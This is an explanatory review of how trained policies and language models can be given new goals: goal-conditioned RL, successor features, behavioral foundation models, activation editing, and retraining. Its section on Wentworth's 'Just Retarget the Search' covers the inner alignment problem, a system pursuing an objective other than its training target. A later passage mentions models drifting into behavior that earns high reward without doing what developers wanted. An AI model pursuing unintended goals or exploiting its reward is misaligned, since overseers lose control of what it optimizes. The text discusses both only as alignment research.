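A planner that has no values for a new goal has to search further or learn new values. Training a network for many goals in advance can avoid this. The resulting policy can pursue a goal it never practiced, without search or further training, if the goal can be expressed in terms the network has learned. How well it does this varies greatly from task to task.

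### The goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input along with the state s, so π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, g). Language models do something similar when they follow a written instruction. Training covers many goals, and a network that learns what they have in common can often reach new ones. A universal value function also takes the goal as input, replacing V(s) and Q(s, a) with V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g). Schaul and colleagues proposed it in 2015, according to *Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020).

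Early in training, most attempts fail. If an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step on which it hasn't reached the goal, a failed attempt yields only −1s and the agent learns nothing from it, as *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the agent learn from these failures by changing the goal afterwards. Suppose a robot tries to push a puck to the edge of a table, but the puck stops in the middle. The training program relabels the middle as the goal, recomputes the rewards and treats the attempt as a success. As a useful side effect, according to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), the relabelled goals start with easy ones that random movement can reach and move closer to the intended goals as the agent improves.

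Relabelling can determine whether an agent learns at all. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) trained a goal-conditioned agent to reach chosen positions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent failed completely until they added relabelling.

### Why "avoid this state" is not a goal

The pursuit test showed that these policies can be given a state to reach but not a state to avoid. Choosing the action with the lowest Q(s, a, g) fails as a way to avoid g, because Q(s, a, g) is the value of an action if the agent heads for g afterwards. Reversing the values in the two-step example failed for the same reason.

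Touati and Ollivier list other tasks that a trained goal-reaching policy can't take on: reaching a target while avoiding forbidden states, going to the nearer of two targets, and collecting rewards spread over many states. A programmer could handle the two targets by comparing the network's values for each. Avoidance is harder, since the network has never learned how to act when it must avoid a state.

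### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a goal by how much different things are worth. Each step has a list of features φ, such as the numbers of apples and pears a robot picks up, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

If an apple is worth 2 and a pear is worth 1, then w = (2, 1). A negative weight makes a feature something to avoid. The value of a policy π is then:

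Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The list ψ^π(s, a) contains the successor features, which are the expected amounts of each feature collected under the policy, with later amounts counting for less. They don't depend on the weights. An agent can learn them with the same methods it uses to learn values, using the features in place of the reward. When the price of apples changes, multiplying the stored ψ by the new w gives the old policy's value under the new prices.

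### Choosing among stored policies

Knowing what an old policy is worth doesn't produce a better one. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and combine them through generalized policy improvement (GPI). For each possible action, the agent computes the value of taking it and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w

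Suppose a robot enters one of two orchards and then takes one of three baskets there:

| Orchard | First basket | Second basket | Third basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 apples | 10 pears | 6 apples and 6 pears |
| Right | 9 apples | 9 pears | 8 apples and 8 pears |

Training has stored one policy for w = (1, 0), which rewards only apples, and one for w = (0, 1), which rewards only pears. Both policies go left. Under the new weights (1, 1), each fruit is worth 1, and either policy would earn 10.

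GPI does better. Going left is worth 10 under both stored policies and going right is worth 9, so the robot goes left. It then compares the baskets. No further choices follow, so each basket's successor features are its contents, and the robot takes the mixed basket for a total of 12.

The best possible total is 16, from the mixed basket on the right, which holds 8 apples and 8 pears. The robot misses it because neither stored policy would take that basket, so the successor features for going right count either 9 apples or 9 pears.

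Barreto and colleagues proved that GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy if the successor features are exact. They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the optimum:

shortfall ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, w_j is the set of weights for which stored policy j is optimal, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The guarantee is strongest when the new weights are close to ones used in training, and can be very loose otherwise. With γ = 0.95, the first factor alone is 40.

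In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up three kinds of objects. The objects' values changed every 20,000 steps, and each change began a new task. Over 250 tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice as much as an agent that reused old policies by another method. That agent earned about twice as much as an ordinary learner. All of them kept learning during each task, so the result reflects both run-time retargeting and retraining.

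In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the information the new goals depended on.

### How people adjust to new rewards and new routes

Successor features generalize the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The successor representation has one feature for each state, so it stores how often an agent following a policy will visit every state from each starting point. The agent in the earlier maze example used this representation, and its predictions still followed its old routes.

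Such an agent adjusts immediately when it learns that a state's reward has changed, because it multiplies the stored visits by the new reward. If a door closes, the stored visits are wrong, and the agent has to relearn them through experience. A planner can adjust to either change if it knows about it.

According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found signs of this pattern in people. In one of their experiments, published in 2017, they taught 58 participants that two starting images led, through different middle images, to different rewards. They then showed participants only the later parts of the sequences, after swapping either the final rewards or the links between the middle and final images. Either swap reversed which starting image was better.

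Participants adjusted their preferences after both kinds of change, but they adjusted more when the rewards changed and took longer to answer when the links changed. An agent with only a successor representation would not have adjusted to the new links, while a pure planner would have adjusted equally to both changes. A mixture of the two fits the results best. People also have difficulty when new rewards call for different choices later on, which is the mistake the robot made about the right orchard.

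### Forward-backward representations

GPI can use only stored policies, and it needs features that capture the reward. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward (FB) representations method learns its own features and a continuous family of policies, each corresponding to a list of d numbers, z.

FB trains two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and the backward network B takes a state that the agent might visit later. Training adjusts them so that

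F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ visits to s′ / frequency of s′ in the training data

where the visits are those expected after action a if the agent then follows policy z. The policy chooses the action that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z. Training uses random values of z and no task rewards.

When a user supplies a reward function r, the program computes

z_r = average of r(s) B(s) over states from the training data

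and runs policy z_r. This works because a policy's value is the sum of its visits to each state times the reward there. Replacing the visits with F · B turns that sum into F(s, a, z) · z_r. Policy z_r always picks the action that maximizes F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is the best action according to its own values. A policy that no single change of action can improve is optimal, so with perfect training this one average would produce the best policy for any reward.

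Avoidance now has a simple form. To reach a target g while staying away from forbidden states f₁, f₂ and so on, the user sets

z = B(g) − λ [ B(f₁) + B(f₂) + … ]

where λ controls how bad the forbidden states are. Touati and Ollivier showed agents following such requests in several environments, including Ms. Pac-Man, and going to the nearer of two targets. They gave example routes for these tasks, not success rates. They did measure success at reaching single targets, where the best version of FB matched agents trained specifically for goals of that kind.

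### Behavioral foundation models

A behavioral foundation model is trained without task rewards and can then produce good policies for a wide range of rewards. Meta built one, called Meta Motivo, that controls the whole body of a simulated humanoid.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) compares several methods on new rewards without further training. It also tests a simpler version of FB, called one-step FB. The table shows some of the results, with each row averaged over four or five tasks. The first four rows are scores out of 1,000, and the last two are success rates.

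| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | HILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 393 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 116 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 352 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 30% |

The models learned behavior useful for new rewards, but no method did well everywhere. HILP was the best of the three at moving a cube and the worst at controlling the cheetah. It had earlier beaten a planner at reaching targets but not at evading a pursuer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that learning distances between states helps when a reward only marks a goal. The comparison did not include agents trained separately for each task, so it doesn't show how much skill the models lost by preparing for every reward at once.

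FB's weakness may come partly from its training. F has to predict the behavior of policies that F defines, so each correction to F also changes what it has to predict. In a world with only three states and three actions, FB had not converged to an exact solution after 100,000 training steps.

One-step FB avoids this circularity by predicting only the behavior that produced the training data. When it receives a reward, it picks the best next action, assuming the agent will then act as it did in the data. That can lead to the orchard mistake, so one-step FB has no guarantee of finding the best policy even with perfect training. It still scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average across ten sets of tasks. In these tests, stable training apparently mattered more than FB's stronger guarantee.

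### Where stored behavior ends and search begins

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) classifies these methods by whether the network stores the best values or actions directly or stores a component from which the program computes them. It also classifies them by whether training uses made-up rewards or no rewards.

| Method | What training stores | Rewards in training | Work for a new reward |
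|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | best values or actions for each goal | made-up goals | enter the goal |
| HILP | best actions for each direction in a latent space | made-up directions | fit a direction |
| Successor features with GPI | future features under each stored policy | none needed | fit weights and compare policies |
| Universal successor features | future features for a policy at every w | made-up weights | fit weights |
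| FB | future visits for a policy at every z | made-up values of z | compute z_r |

The first two methods store values or actions directly, and the other three store a component. Universal successor features resemble FB but use features that are chosen or learned separately.

None of the five methods trains further or plans with a world model when given a new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which the computation needed for a new reward can't grow with the number of stored behaviors. GPI fails this standard because it compares every stored policy. It does a small search at run time, but only over the next action and which stored policy to follow afterwards.

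They also divide each method's error into three parts. Reward error comes from describing the reward inexactly, inference error from failing to find the best policy for the described reward, and approximation error from imperfect training. They measured all three in a grid world with 104 squares. Adding features reduced the successor-feature methods' reward error, but GPI's inference error grew because a fixed number of stored policies had to cover a larger range of goals. Universal successor features had no inference error but more approximation error, since one network had to represent every policy. The methods' total errors were similar.

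### What the user has to know about the reward

To redirect one of these models, a user has to describe the new reward in a form the model accepts. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) points out that most of these models need a set of states and the reward for each. If the reward is a formula, a program can apply it to stored states. But if the reward is a person's reaction or the price of electricity, the agent may have to visit a state to learn its reward.

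Bagot and colleagues used the model's own policies to explore, without changing the network's weights. After each step, their program estimates the reward weights from the rewards so far. It then tries many task vectors and favors those whose policies are expected to earn a high reward or lead to features that the agent has rarely seen.

Bagot and colleagues tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with noisy rewards. The agent could carry out the best policy after about 100 to 150 observations, while a complete list of the squares would take 81. All the test rewards were weighted sums of the model's nine features. They acknowledge that the method fails if the features don't capture the reward.

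### Rewards and actions that training left out

For example, suppose each of the nine features marks one 3-by-3 block of the grid. A reward of 1 on a single square then becomes 1/9 on all nine squares of its block. If one square is worth 1 and another in the same block is worth −1, the best fit is zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer one square to the other.

FB learns its own features, but they have the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact solution needs at least as many numbers in z as there are pairs of states and actions. The grid with 104 squares and four moves would need 416, and a continuous world would need infinitely many. With fewer numbers, the predicted values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already noted that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In one maze, an agent with 25 numbers often stopped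 next to its goal. But about 100 numbers were enough to navigate Ms. Pac-Man, so useful goals may often need far fewer than an exact solution does.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that features learned by predicting the next latent state can collapse, leading to poor results on new rewards. PLDM needed extra terms in its training loss to prevent the same problem.

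Even with good features, the method used to fit the weights matters. The usual method, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is linear regression on sampled rewards. This minimizes the average error over all the sampled states, but an agent's success may depend on a few states with high rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fit can be poor at those states, so the program may not select the best policy the model contains.

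Another limit is the range of behavior in the training data. Like the planner in Zhang and colleagues' theorems, a behavioral foundation model can use the same experience for every reward, but that experience has to include the actions a new goal requires. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained FB on data from a maze after removing every move to the left. FB overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither of two targets, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. A version trained to give low values to actions missing from the data reached both.

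## Can the goal of a trained network be edited or retrained?

A behavioral foundation model can be given a new reward only if its learned features can express that reward. If a network has no suitable input for a goal, engineers can edit its internal activity while it runs or retrain its weights. In experiments so far, edits have changed where a maze-solving network goes and which word a language model uses to end a line, but not the final goal of either system. Retraining can change more, but it can also destroy skills, and it works best on behavior the network was already close to producing.

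### Just Retarget the Search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed making AI systems safe by editing their goals, a plan he called "Just Retarget the Search". The plan assumes that training gives a system a general-purpose search process that can work toward many different goals. It also assumes that the system forms an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as human values or the user's intentions. An engineer with good enough tools for reading networks would locate both, then make the concept the goal of the search.

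PLDM's cost function is easy to replace because programmers wrote it as a separate part. Wentworth's proposal concerns a search somewhere in a network's weights that nobody designed.

A system trained on one objective may end up pursuing another, which researchers call the inner alignment problem. Wentworth argued that setting the goal directly would eliminate this problem. People would still have to choose a safe goal. He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expected engineers to repeat the edit throughout training so that a system with the wrong goal couldn't develop before they intervened.

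### Rohin Shah's objections

In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search. He considered the prediction a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. Search also takes more computation than heuristics (rules of thumb that quickly lead to a good answer), and training favors efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in coming up with those plans.

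Changing the goal used to compare plans may achieve little if the system only generates plans that serve the original goal. Suppose a system generates ten good plans for winning a game and picks the best. If an engineer reverses the final comparison, the system picks the worst of the ten, which may still win.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't require listing and comparing whole plans. Route-finding algorithms such as A* build partial routes and use an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to extend. A program can generate such estimates for any destination, for example by ignoring the walls in a maze.

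Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. If the whole system is one search with one permanent goal, training would strongly favor shortcuts for that goal, which would stop working when the goal changed. If the search is instead a subroutine that the system uses for many smaller problems, another part of the system chooses those problems, and an engineer would have to change that part to redirect the system.

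Wentworth meant something like the subroutine. A search that breaks a large problem into smaller ones can call itself on each of them, so a flexible goal input is useful during training. He proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call and leaving the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why the method would fail on it. But he expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

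Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be retargeted. Shah didn't think anyone could do it easily, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed to a colleague who in two years had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and arranged to ship books abroad by Christmas.

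That example shows how readily people take on new subgoals. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because the colleague presumably did all these tasks for his own reasons, which nobody had to change.

Another commenter, who gave the example of Stockfish and its pawns, worried that a retargeted system might lose to one that kept its original goal, because specialized shortcuts can make a system many times faster. Someone replied that people with such good tools could probably retarget all the relevant systems, so inefficiency would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

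Shah also objected on practical grounds, because he preferred safety methods that still help when tools for reading networks are crude. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, and one can point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens. A rough reading of a network's activity can support such a warning, but retargeting requires an engineer to find and change the right part of the network.

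### Heuristics for the world or for the goal

Wentworth expanded his reply in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. A person planning a trip to the grocery store can do this without comparing thousands of complete trips. They start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, find a free hour, and then pick a store near where they will be.

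Wentworth argues that heuristics of this kind depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a movie. A search guided by such heuristics would keep much of its effectiveness if its goal changed.

Evidence from games supports this only in part. Straight-line distance is a heuristic that works for any destination in a maze, but the Hex networks' learned guidance was so specific to its goal that they lost every game of Misère Hex. Leon Lang, a commenter on the post, read Wentworth's claim as applying at least to goals of a similar type, such as reaching different cities. Winning and losing the same game are not goals of a similar type. The proposal therefore depends both on whether a network searches at all and on whether its heuristics are mostly about the world or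 mostly about one goal.

### Finding the right concept

Even a network with a retargetable search might not contain a usable concept of the new goal. Wentworth expected that setting the goal would be more like writing it in the network's internal language than choosing a concept from a list. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mentions several candidate goals, including human values, the user's intentions and imitation of a human. He guessed that the last two would be easier to express than human values.

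His hope depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds form much the same concepts when they learn about the same world. But a network may not learn a concept that never affects its training. If a MuZero model leaves out a vase because the vase never affected its reward, an engineer has no concept of the vase to use when giving the search a new goal.

Wentworth still favors retargeting the search, and his annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), again ends with it. The update treats natural abstraction as the main bottleneck and says that how networks represent the structure of the world is a wide-open question. A commenter objected that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that has them. Love and humor, for example, may be less natural concepts for an AI than for humans, and values built on them might not generalize in an AI as they do in people.

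### Moving the cheese in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first detailed attempt to edit a trained policy's goal. The policy was a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Using three measurements, including the distance to the cheese, the researchers correctly predicted which it would do in 82% of mazes. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese would have been right in 71%.

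About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced these 11 grids with the same grids from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11%.

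They then set one number in one grid to a large positive value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated the typical probability that the network would take each step along the direct path there. The average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

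These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move would be less than 3%. Squares near the usual route to the top-right corner were easier to target than distant ones. Moving the real cheese also worked better than any of these edits, so the network must track the cheese in other ways that the researchers hadn't found, even though it has only 3.5 million parameters.

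The edit changed a feature of the input, not the final goal. The network acted as if the cheese were somewhere else, and it sometimes ignored the false location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Two other edits came closer to changing the goal. The researchers calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted it while the network ran. The network became much less likely to seek the cheese, but often because the edit had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make the network seek cheese more. A similar edit made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner, but the reverse edit did not make it less likely to go there.

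These edits changed the balance between two destinations the network already had. None gave it a new kind of goal, such as staying away from the cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't identify a search inside the network, so the experiment doesn't test Wentworth's first assumption.

### Replacing a planned rhyme

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic edited a target that a language model had formed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning.

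When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", the model wrote a line that led to "green" instead. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line 70% of the time with the word whose feature they had added. The edit worked only when they made it at the line break.

This edit changed a subgoal, the planned word for one line, while the model's larger task was still to continue the poem. In some published examples the new word didn't rhyme, so the edit made the model worse at that task. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

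Researchers have since tried similar edits on models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing internal activity changed the planned rhyme, and the words leading up to it, in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that such an edit changed the words before the rhyme more than ordinary random variation did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in the two smallest models. Hanna and Ameisen also found that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

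Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters and could not find a plan at the line break that he could edit. Adding a feature for a word there made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change. He then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he made no edit.

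Edits just before the rhyming word were more effective. In two of seven combinations of model and analysis tool, they raised the probability of the new word to 0.48 and 0.85. But an edit at that point changes the next word directly, so it can work even if the model has no plan.

Jacopin considers his results a limit on the Anthropic finding, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller and his tools cruder. He chose features by the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan that the model stores in another form. Replacing all the activity at the line break avoids this problem, so the result of that test is stronger evidence against a plan there.

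### Retraining a chess network

People can retrain a network without finding where it stores its goal. Miłosz and colleagues retrained the Chessformer network in several ways, for 2,000 steps each. In most runs, the network played against itself without search, and training rewarded moves that improved its expected result. Each run used 1,024 moves per step, or about 2 million moves in total. In one other run, the network learned chess puzzle solutions from labeled examples.

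The self-play runs differed in how they kept the network from settling on too few moves. One run rewarded variety of any kind. Another penalized the network for dropping moves to which the original network gave high probability, and a third penalized it for adopting moves to which the original gave low probability.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
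| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play only | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play, reward for variety | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Self-play, penalty for dropping original moves | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play, penalty for adopting unlikely moves | 94.8% | 62.7% | +16 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The differences among the self-play ratings are small relative to their uncertainty of about 8 points, except for the puzzle run. That run produced the largest gains on puzzles, including ones the network had never seen, but the retrained network scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original.

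Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of training positions. The puzzles came from outside the network's own games, so training on them improved its tactics but didn't maintain the rest of its play. But the puzzle run also used labeled answers instead of self-play, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the positions from that of the training method.

The network lost much of its strength at winning games after 2,000 steps of training to find winning moves in puzzles, even though this is a small change of goal compared with trying to lose.

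### What self-play could correct

Miłosz and colleagues also examined which mistakes self-play had corrected in the two runs with penalties tied to the original network. That network had chosen a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions.

| Probability the original gave to the right move | Positions | Corrected by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 390 | none |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
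| over 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Self-play mostly corrected mistakes where the network had already ranked the right move highly. It corrected 29% of mistakes when the right move had been the network's second choice, and none when it had been sixth or lower.

One reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the moves a network plays, so it rarely reinforces a good move that the network almost never plays. The runs were also short, and their penalties kept the network close to the original, so longer runs or weaker penalties might have corrected more.

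This could be a serious obstacle when the new goal is very different. A network trained to win probably assigns very low probability to many of the moves that would force an opponent to checkmate it. An engineer could supply those moves as labeled examples, if available, or make the network explore more widely. But wide exploration can weaken its play. With the strongest reward for variety and no adjustment to make it play more decisively in settled positions, the network lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original, although it still solved 83% of puzzles.

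Retraining can nevertheless reach an opposite goal, as it did when the Hex network learned to win at Misère Hex.

### What happens to the old behavior

In Miłosz and colleagues' experiments, retraining often suppressed old behavior without removing it. After the two penalized runs, the network also failed some puzzles it had solved before. In 92% to 93% of these cases, the correct move was still its second choice, so a small further change could make it the first choice again.

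Self-play without any penalty or reward for variety suppressed alternatives much more strongly. When the original network chose moves at random according to their probabilities, 95% of its play was spread over about 22,000 different four-move openings (two moves by each side). After this run, a single opening accounted for 99.9%. The typical probability of playing out a complete mate in five also fell from 16% to 1%. Later retraining by self-play would have fewer near misses to promote.

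A network that gives an answer a low probability may still have the underlying knowledge. Miłosz and colleagues describe an earlier study of a related Leela network, in which the middle layers often identified a winning move but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. Editing the network's activity to counter this preference for safer moves restored most of the suppressed wins. Behavior that retraining has suppressed could also remain in a network and be restored by editing.

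Developers commonly fine-tune language models with the kind of penalty used in one of the chess runs, which discourages behavior that the original model was unlikely to produce. The penalty is meant to stop a model from drifting into strange behavior that earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. It also makes it harder to train the model to behave very differently from the original.

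## How far do language models plan toward an objective given in text?

Users can give a language model a new goal in the text it reads, without editing or retraining the model. By early 2026, the best models could plan almost as well toward goals written in meaningless symbols as toward goals in ordinary words. Models were less reliable when an instruction reversed a familiar goal. Preferences from training also biased some of their answers when the prompt asked only for accuracy.

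### Instructions as goals

Developers teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on examples of good responses, and then by rewarding the responses that people prefer. The result is an amortized policy with the goal as part of its input. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, write it as

y ∼ p_θ(y | prompt(x))

where x is a problem, prompt(x) is the same problem wrapped in instructions, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the answer. This is the goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) in another notation, but it can take in a much wider range of goals, including things to avoid.

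A reward function returns a number for every outcome, so a planner can use it to compare two outcomes without interpreting anything. A language model given the instruction "put the orange block on the blue one" has to interpret it, and it ordinarily answers without scoring how well the result meets the request. The instruction doesn't supply a score, so if a search needs one, the model or a program around it has to produce it.

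### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues built a search by having a program ask one model different questions. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The program repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** The program gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next steps. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4.
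2. **Predict.** The model writes down which numbers would remain, in this case 4, 4 and 10.
3. **Score.** The program asks the model whether those numbers can reach 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program asks three times to make the score more reliable.
4. **Expand.** The program keeps the five best options and starts again from each. After three rounds, one number remains.

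Only the scoring step mentions 24. Suppose a user wants 26 instead. From 4, 4 and 10, the model could subtract to leave 4 and 6, or multiply to leave 10 and 16:

| Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Can they make 26? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | yes, 4 × 6 | no |
| 10 and 16 | no | yes, 10 + 16 |

Changing the target from 24 to 26 in the scoring question and any worked examples reverses both scores and sends the search down the other branch. A value network trained on the Game of 24 would need retraining to do the same. But the change works only if the model scores progress toward 26 as accurately as progress toward 24, and Yao and colleagues tested only 24.

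GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard games when it wrote out its steps in a single chain of thought, and 74% when it searched with Tree of Thoughts. Repeated guessing explains only part of this gain. When the researchers sampled 100 chains per game and counted a success if any of them was right, GPT-4 solved 49%. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first step, and a chain has no procedure for going back.

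The same method can handle goals that are hard to write as a formula. In a writing task, the model drafted several plans for a passage, then voted for the most promising one.

### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which gives prediction a larger role. RAP uses one language model both to choose actions and to predict their results. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, to decide which sequences of actions to explore.

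Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which an agent rearranges blocks into specified stacks. The program lists the legal moves, and the model predicts the arrangement each would produce. Each move then gets two scores. The first is the probability the model gives to the move, which works like a policy prior. The researchers found this score useful near the goal but less reliable far from it. The second score counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement meets.

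If the user changes the goal, the count adapts exactly, because a program computes it from the new list of conditions. The first score adapts only as far as the model has learned to connect instructions with good moves. Like AlphaZero, the method therefore combines a replaceable objective with a learned guess, but unlike AlphaZero's, its guess can respond to a written goal.

A model with 33 billion parameters solved an average of 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves when it used RAP, and almost none when it used a chain of thought. *PlanU* (2025) later compared RAP with another search method, Tree of Thoughts, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Blocksworld, RAP did better than Tree of Thoughts, which did better than a chain of thought.

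*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Tree of Thoughts as a generator, an evaluator and a search algorithm. Newer models don't always need such help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares a system of agents with the same models working alone on four sets of planning problems. With GPT-5.4, the agents solved every problem in three of the sets, while the model alone did much worse. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agents made almost no difference, because the model alone already solved about 97% of the problems. Such models often reason at length before answering, and whether that reasoning is itself a search is a separate question.

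### Planning with disguised names

A model may solve a planning problem because it can plan or because it has read many similar problems. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of tests to help distinguish these explanations. One of them, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the structure of every Blocksworld problem but changes the names of the actions and relations, so a model can't use familiar words such as "stack" as clues. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, which never uses the meanings of the names.

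Early language models depended heavily on the meanings of the names in a planning problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models on 600 small problems. The best model solved 62.6% of the plain versions, but none solved even 5% of the versions with disguised names. Telling GPT-4 what each disguised name stood for raised its score only to 10%.

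OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Replacing the names with random strings lowered its score to 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop on delivery problems, from 94% to 52%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every Blocksworld problem, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

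The gap has since narrowed a lot. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes models from 2026, tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds. Some were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. The models used no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
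|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the names, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5. It also wrote much more reasoning for the disguised problems. In that reasoning, it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, so it might have relied on what it had read about them. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four kinds and seven fewer in the four it never recognized, so familiarity with the recognized kinds can't explain most of its success.

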